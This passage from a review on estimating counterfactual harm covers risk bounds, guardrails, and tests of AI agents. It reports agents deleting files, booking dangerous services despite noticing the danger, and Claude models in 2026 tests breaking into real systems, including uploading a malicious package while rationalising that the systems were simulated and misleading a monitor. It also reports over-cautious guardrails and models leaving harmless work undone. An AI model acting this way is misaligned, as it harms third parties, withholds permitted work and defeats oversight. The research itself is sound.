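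Straitouri and colleagues rule out the second kind by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that an expert who picks the correct label from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. No experiment can confirm this, because an expert who has already answered a question using one list can't answer it afresh using another.

Under this assumption, the designer can choose a threshold by counting. If the list would have harmed $k$ of $n$ past cases, the method accepts the smallest threshold for which

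$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le c$$

where $c$ is the limit on harm. The added 1 treats the next case as harmed. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, at most nine can be harmed. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold passes at 1%, even if none of them was harmed. The method, known as conformal risk control, takes so little computation that the researchers ran all their experiments on one Mac with 16 GB of memory.

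The guarantee holds on average over random samples of past cases and over the next case. It requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it doesn't ensure that the limit holds within any particular group. The paper also states that every threshold above the chosen one respects the limit, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that violates the limit.

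In tests with five classifiers, the selected thresholds typically kept harm within the limit, but the method often rejected other safe thresholds. Larger samples reduced this problem. Every list that could omit labels caused some harm, and a 1% limit ruled out the threshold with the highest accuracy. A second dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used the lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. These tests don't check the method's underlying assumption, because they measured harm with a formula derived from it.

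A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that experts do at least as well on average with a shorter list that includes the correct label. If this holds, then among cases where the list includes the correct label, at least as many experts gain from the list as lose. Only experts who would have been wrong without the list can gain, so their share is an upper limit on the share who lose.

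That limit can be very loose. At one noise level, people working alone were right about 77% of the time. A list of all 16 labels changes nothing and so does no harm, but the weaker assumption guarantees only that it does harm in at most 23% of cases.

### Worst cases over many steps

For Markov decision processes, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest probability of each move that could have happened at each step of a recorded episode. They then work backwards to find the policy with the best worst case:

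$$V_t(s)=\max_a\min_{\tilde P}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $\tilde P$ ranges over the counterfactual probabilities that the bounds allow. The policy's average return in the recorded case is at least $V_0$ under every causal model that satisfies the assumptions.

A planner can instead bound the harm of a recorded episode by fixing the default policy and replacing the minimum with a maximum. The final reward should be the amount by which the recorded total falls short of the default's total, so the state must include a running total. Subtracting the recorded total from a bound on the default's average total would not be enough, because averaging first can hide losses.

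The formulas make the method fast. On a small navigation task, it took 0.26 seconds, while the usual alternative, which samples from the Gumbel-max model, took 56 seconds. On a model of sepsis treatment, it took about 11 minutes and the alternative took 49. The robust policies had an average worst-case return of 1,660 on the sepsis model, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model.

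In uncertain environments, the robust policies often repeated the recorded actions because they couldn't guarantee an improvement. For one disastrous sepsis episode, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust policy, but neither reliably improved on what had happened.

These guarantees depend on two assumptions about how the real and imagined worlds resemble each other. Counterfactual stability, which the Gumbel-max model satisfies, means that a different action can change the observed outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed one's. Counterfactual monotonicity means that seeing an outcome occur can't lower its probability under a different action, and seeing a possible outcome fail to occur can't raise its probability under that action.

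The stability assumption fails for Treatment 2. It implies, as the Gumbel-max model does, that everyone who died on the drug would have died without it. The upper bound on harm is therefore zero, but the true rate is 10%. Without either assumption, the upper bound is 20%, which is valid.

Lally and colleagues note that users can remove the assumptions. They consider the assumptions mild because adding them narrows the ranges only slightly, from an average width of 0.646 to 0.552 in the most uncertain navigation task and from 0.140 to 0.138 in the sepsis model. But we can't tell from average width whether the assumptions exclude the true values.

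In a later paper, Lally and colleagues allow for transition probabilities estimated from data. They calculate a confidence interval for each probability and find the widest counterfactual range consistent with all of them. If the two assumptions hold and the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are correct with at least 90% confidence. The table gives average bounds on the return of one policy whose true value was 333.

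| Data | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 recorded paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data closes the gap to the last row, but the range that remains comes from not knowing the causal model. The method also requires that no hidden cause influences both the actions and their results.

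### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. The theories can use any yes-or-no definition of harm, including a counterfactual one.

The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. If $w_n$ is the current probability of the theory in position $n$, the guardrail keeps that theory if

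$$w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer chooses. The harm estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives it.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Bayesian updating then never lowers that theory's probability below $\delta$ times its prior. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that product, the guardrail keeps the true theory, because the sum in the brackets is at most 1. The estimate is then at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every step.

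This makes the guardrail very cautious when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game with 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories.

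A limit on the risk of each action also allows risk to accumulate across actions. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent died often when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. To keep the total risk over those steps below 10%, the limit would have to be about 0.4% per action.

For counterfactual harm, more data may never make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose three theories predict the same survival rates for treatment 2 but imply harm rates of zero, 10% and 20%. Ordinary outcome data can't distinguish between them, so their relative probabilities never change. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps all three and its harm estimate stays at 20%. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations that eventually becomes reliable if the true theory has a positive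 prior. That bound doesn't apply here because it requires every theory to predict different data.

The game was small enough for the researchers to check every theory. For realistic problems, they suggest training a network to estimate the probabilities and find cautious theories quickly. They list the resulting errors as an open problem because an agent might learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate. Finding the set of plausible theories is also much harder than estimating the probabilities.

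### A published bound that missed the true value

Any of these guarantees can fail if a planner treats a small sample as exact. Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate this with their 700 hypothetical patients. The published formula implies that at most 1.5% of patients recover only if treated, but the true share in the alternative model is 15%. If treatment is the default, withholding it would harm these patients. A planner that relied on the formula and had a 5% limit on harm would therefore approve withholding treatment, harming 15% of all patients.

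In the alternative model, some women recover only with treatment and the rest only without it. The recovery rates of treated and untreated women must therefore add up to 100%, but in the records they are about 1% and 11%, so no noise distribution makes this model match the records exactly. The published formula considers only models that match exactly, so it excludes the true one.

Under Zaffalon and colleagues' model, the chance of as few recoveries among treated women as the records show is less than 1 in $10^{28}$. They consider the records plausible because the two log-likelihoods have a ratio of 0.71, but a ratio of logarithms is a poor measure of how probable the records are. Applying the same formula to the model's true probabilities instead of the sample frequencies gives a valid upper bound of about 22%.

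They conclude that nobody can guarantee such bounds without knowing the structural equations. The example supports the narrower conclusion that the bounds need a margin for sampling error. Small samples can cause the same failure even in an ordinary model. If only ten patients receive treatment 2, there is an 11% chance that none dies, and the formula then gives an upper bound of zero. Using a 95% upper confidence limit for the death rate would raise that bound to 26%. Knowing the equations still helps, because a planner can then check whether any noise distribution fits the records and decline to give a bound if none does.

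### Over-caution and harmful defaults

A valid upper bound on harm can still lead to bad decisions. A hospital that knows only survival rates and limits harm to 10% has to reject both treatments, because either could harm up to 20% of patients. Evidence that treatment 1 either cures or does nothing would reduce its bound to zero.

Rejecting an action is safe only if the alternative is safe. In the game that Bengio and colleagues used, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. But a doctor who rejects every treatment leaves the patient sick, and a pilot can't stop in mid-air. The default action has zero harm by definition, so it always meets a harm limit, even if most people do badly under it.

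One response is to measure harm in both directions, as Kallus did for each pair of job programmes. Giving treatment 2 harms between 0% and 20% of patients compared with withholding it, while withholding it harms between 30% and 50% compared with giving it. Since 30% is more than 20%, the hospital can show that withholding treatment 2 harms more patients, even though it doesn't know either exact rate.

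But this comparison no longer needs counterfactuals. The harm of withholding the drug is the benefit of giving it, and Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in survival. A planner that gives both harms equal weight therefore maximises survival. Making it more cautious about harm from treatment than about harm from withholding treatment requires a moral reason to favour the default.

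## Do deployed AI agents misjudge the harm they cause?

Many AI agents now in use are language models that use tools to read mail, write code and make bookings. The studies and incident reports below concern ordinary harms, such as deleted files and dangerous bookings, and none describes a deployed agent that optimises counterfactual harm. Most of the evidence comes from tests.

Suppose an assistant books a 40 °C hot tub for a pregnant woman who has been told to avoid water above 38 °C. The assistant may never have considered whether the booking could hurt her (a missing estimate), may have judged it safe (a wrong estimate), or may have recognised the danger and booked it anyway (an ignored estimate). Increasing the harm aversion $\lambda$ might help with an ignored estimate, but it can't correct a missing or zero estimate.

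Different kinds of evidence can reveal different failures.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The result of a task | That harm occurred, but not why |
| Answers to separate questions | Whether the model can recognise the danger |
| Reasoning written before the action | Whether the model mentioned the danger, though the text may not reflect what drove the action |
| Reruns with altered evidence | Whether a different estimate leads to a different action |
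| Choices with the harm already stated | How the model weighs harm, but not whether it would have foreseen it |

### What conduct reveals

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless tasks and ran automatic tests for success and for a particular kind of damage. One task was to write a script that appended one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent prevented duplicates by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage tested for.

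Those figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused it. They also don't show why the damage happened. The agent may have overlooked the loss of the file's contents, assumed nobody needed them, or accepted the loss.

Watching an agent for longer may not reveal whether it misjudges the harm it causes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer could infer from unlimited records of an agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model, maximises expected utility in that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment. If every outcome is either good or bad, the observer can conclude only that the expected harm of a decision in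 the agent's own model lies within the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

For example, an agent that gives treatment 2 might have a model in which the drug harms nobody or one in which it harms 20% of patients, and it would act the same way in either case. (The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 50% for this drug, which is the range for patients who would survive with or without it. The paper's own definition of harm leads to the range of zero to 20%.)

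The result depends partly on assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, since such an agent's estimate of harm doesn't affect its choices. If a harm-averse agent consistently preferred treatment 1 to treatment 2, an observer would learn something about its estimates.

Bellot and colleagues found that an agent's behavior reveals even less about how fair it considers its decisions. They measure fairness by how a person's expected outcome would change if that person had belonged to a different group. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the agent's own estimate of this change could lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero. Observers therefore can't tell from its behavior whether the agent considers its decision unfair or close to fair.

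Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment is also difficult. In one example, two causal models agree on every observed result of two treatments. If patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the second 20% in one model, compared with 40% and 80% in the other. The better treatment therefore depends on which model the agent has. If the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

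### Whether agents foresee the harm

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise risks as well as whether they avoid them. It gave nine older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three tests built from the same 328 risky episodes. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when an action was described in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and 78% of the time on average when they saw the full record of an episode. When they had to continue the episode themselves from just before the risky step, they acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

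The tests exaggerate the gap. Every episode was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests, while passing the third required the highest possible safety score. But GPT-4o's rate of safe actions rose from 9% to 72% when a second copy of it reviewed each proposed action with the help of a general description of the situation. Many of its failures therefore probably occurred because it didn't estimate the harm, though it was able to.

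Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated the failures more carefully in *SEAM*. The hot tub booking is one of their 600 scenarios. In each, one page contains a fact about a person and another contains a fact about an item, and neither is alarming alone. Each scenario has a harmless version (for the hot tub, water at 32 °C), so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. In another version, the user's instructions state the danger in one sentence. Server logs record which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed.

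The table shows the share of runs in which agents took the harmful action. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | Danger only on screen, no thinking | Danger only on screen, thinking | Danger stated by user, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | 70.9% | 17.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 40.4% | 5.0% |
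| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 47.3% | 1.6% |

These agents opened the page with the crucial fact about the person in at least 99% of runs and completed more than 90% of the harmless twin tasks, so they had the information and could do the work. Thinking reduced harm in all four models but didn't eliminate it in any.

Thinking also changed the kind of failure. Two other language models classified what the DeepSeek agents had written before each harmful action as follows. Ranges show where their classifications differed.

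| Written before the harmful action | V4.1, no thinking | V4.1, thinking | October version, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the fact about the person | 98.8% | 24–26% | 5–10% |
| Mentions the fact but no conflict | 0.3% | 7–11% | 8–10% |
| States the conflict | 0.9% | 63–69% | 81–87% |

Agents without thinking wrote little before acting, so their silence about harm is weak evidence of how they judged it. Zhou and colleagues also showed the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. Models without thinking said "stop" on 62% to 73% of harmful tasks and on 38% to 44% of harmless ones, so they estimated harm poorly even when asked. With thinking, they said "stop" on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of harmless ones.

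Agents ignored their own estimates of harm more often with thinking enabled, even though total harm fell. DeepSeek-V4.1 stated the conflict and then caused the harm in fewer than 1% of all runs without thinking, but in about a third of all runs with thinking.

The agents may have lost some of these estimates rather than ignored them. The test didn't pass a model's private reasoning from one step to the next, so a danger noted early could be missing by the final page. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1 on that page and asked whether the action should go ahead. Its answer was "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on a record open at the time, but in 2% to 14% when the fact had appeared in an email it opened earlier.

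The problem extends beyond harm. When the researchers replaced safety limits with budget limits, DeepSeek-V4.1 with thinking broke 93% of the budget limits that appeared only on screen, compared with 53% of the corresponding safety limits.

Three proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they also left more of the harmless work undone. With little thinking, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84% of the harmless twins. With more thinking, its harm rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, but it completed only 24% of them, mostly because it ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5 also completed fewer harmless twins with thinking (42%) than without (66%).

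Tang and colleagues' results suggest that longer reasoning helps more when a model is told what to reason about. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, acted safely 16% of the time by default, much like the other models, but 69% of the time when its instructions included safety guidelines. That was the largest improvement of any model they tested with the guidelines.

### Choosing harm to protect a goal

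Some tests state the harm outright, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, pairs of goals and harms. For each pair, the model had to either cause the harm or lose the goal.

They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used many such answers to give every goal and harm a score. Let $D_{ij}$ be how strongly the model favours committing harm $j$ to protect goal $i$, measured as the logarithm of the odds. They tested the rule

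$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G\,G_i+\beta_H\,H_j$$

where $G_i$ is the importance of the goal, $H_j$ is the severity of the harm, and $\alpha$, $\beta_G$ and $\beta_H$ are fitted constants. The two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A more important goal moved the model towards harm, and a more severe harm moved it towards refusal.

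The rule resembles the harm-penalised utility because a given harm counts equally against every goal. But $H_j$ is the model's rating of a described act, made without comparing it to what would otherwise have happened. The result is evidence about how one model chooses once it knows the harm, not about whether it would have foreseen that harm.

Jaipersaud and Creager also explain why a low rate of harm can be misleading. The rate is the probability that the agent reaches a decision, multiplied by the probability that the decision is harmful. An agent that reaches a decision in 20% of runs and chooses harm in half of those has a harm rate of only 10%. When their model had to act through a simulated computer environment, its low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and only a small part from refusals.

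### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The tests ran without the safeguards used on released models, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

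In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators later showed each piece of evidence it had received, out of context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged the system to be real for only 1% of its actions.

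One can interpret this as a failed abduction, a wrong inference about a hidden fact, in this case whether the systems were real. Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning". If $q$ is the probability that the systems were real, and $\ell$ is the loss their owners would suffer if they were, the expected harm of an attack is $q\ell$. A model that wrongly concludes that $q$ is close to zero will estimate almost no expected harm, even if it estimates $\ell$ correctly.

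The gap between 79% and 1% alone doesn't prove a faulty inference, because the model had been told that it was offline and a good simulation would also produce realistic evidence. But enough evidence should overcome a strong initial belief. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that the systems are real, and then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely if they are, should end at 91%. Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge that the systems might be real. When investigators paused the record early on and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but it did so in almost none by the time it published the package.

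Other evidence fits the interpretation less well. In abduction, a model estimates first and chooses its action based on the estimate. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead, although it had received no new evidence. The investigators also reran a key decision with stronger signs that the system was real. The model wrote that the system might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. However, an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have both misjudged the chance that its target was real and ignored its own estimate when deciding whether to proceed.

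An internal research model made something closer to a plain error of inference. It spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) considering whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns, despite its long reasoning. When investigators began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, it stopped the attack in every rerun.

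Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of runs in which it interacted with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Its mistake was to assume that it had permission, and in reruns it questioned this in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

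As in the booking tests, earlier information had less influence. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The model's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A harm estimate that relies on an agent's own account of its situation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

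Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Computing counterfactuals for a language model

Over several steps, the result of the default action can depend on what a language model would have done in a situation that did not occur. The most direct way to estimate this is to apply the Gumbel-max model to the random choice of each token. This method infers the noise behind the observed tokens and reuses that noise with the new text.

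Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, show why this can give meaningless answers. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. The counterfactual is that it meets a lion in the jungle instead, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the first choice makes the token "2" more likely in the second, so the method treats the agent's caution with the bear as evidence that it would have been reckless with the lion.

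Their method works on the meaning of an action instead. A person or another model first defines a set of meanings, such as cautious and courageous. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning of the observed action, here "cautious".
2. Use that noise to find how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Convert the meanings back into actions that are possible there.

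If $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ a possible action and $y'$ a meaning, the last step is

$$P^*(a'\mid s')=\sum_{y'}P^*(y'\mid s')\,\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

where $P^*$ marks probabilities that take the observed action into account. Suppose the model would normally choose the three jungle options with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and only option 2 is courageous. If step 2 gives a 90% probability of caution, option 2 falls to 10%, and the other two share the remaining 90% in their original proportions, which gives 36% and 54%.

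The researchers tested the method on small language models. In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether each person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token method. In another test, they changed one word of a prompt and checked the emotion of the text that followed. For GPT-2 XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token method. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 5% and 37%. The advantage was smaller when another language model chose the meanings. On the emotion prompts, the meaning then changed in 27% of cases compared with 54% for GPT-2 XL, and 41% compared with 67% for Llama. For a set of text games about ethical choices, the researchers gave only illustrative examples.

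These tests measure whether the method preserves the chosen meaning, as it is designed to do. They can't show that the counterfactuals are correct, because nobody knows what the model would actually have written. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals average out to the model's ordinary behaviour, but many couplings have that property, just as many tables fit the hospital's survival rates.

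The method needs no access to a model's internal workings, but it needs many samples of the model's output, which takes a lot of computation. It also covers only part of the harm calculation. It can predict that an assistant would have chosen a cooler pool, but predicting how that would have affected the guest requires a causal model of her health.
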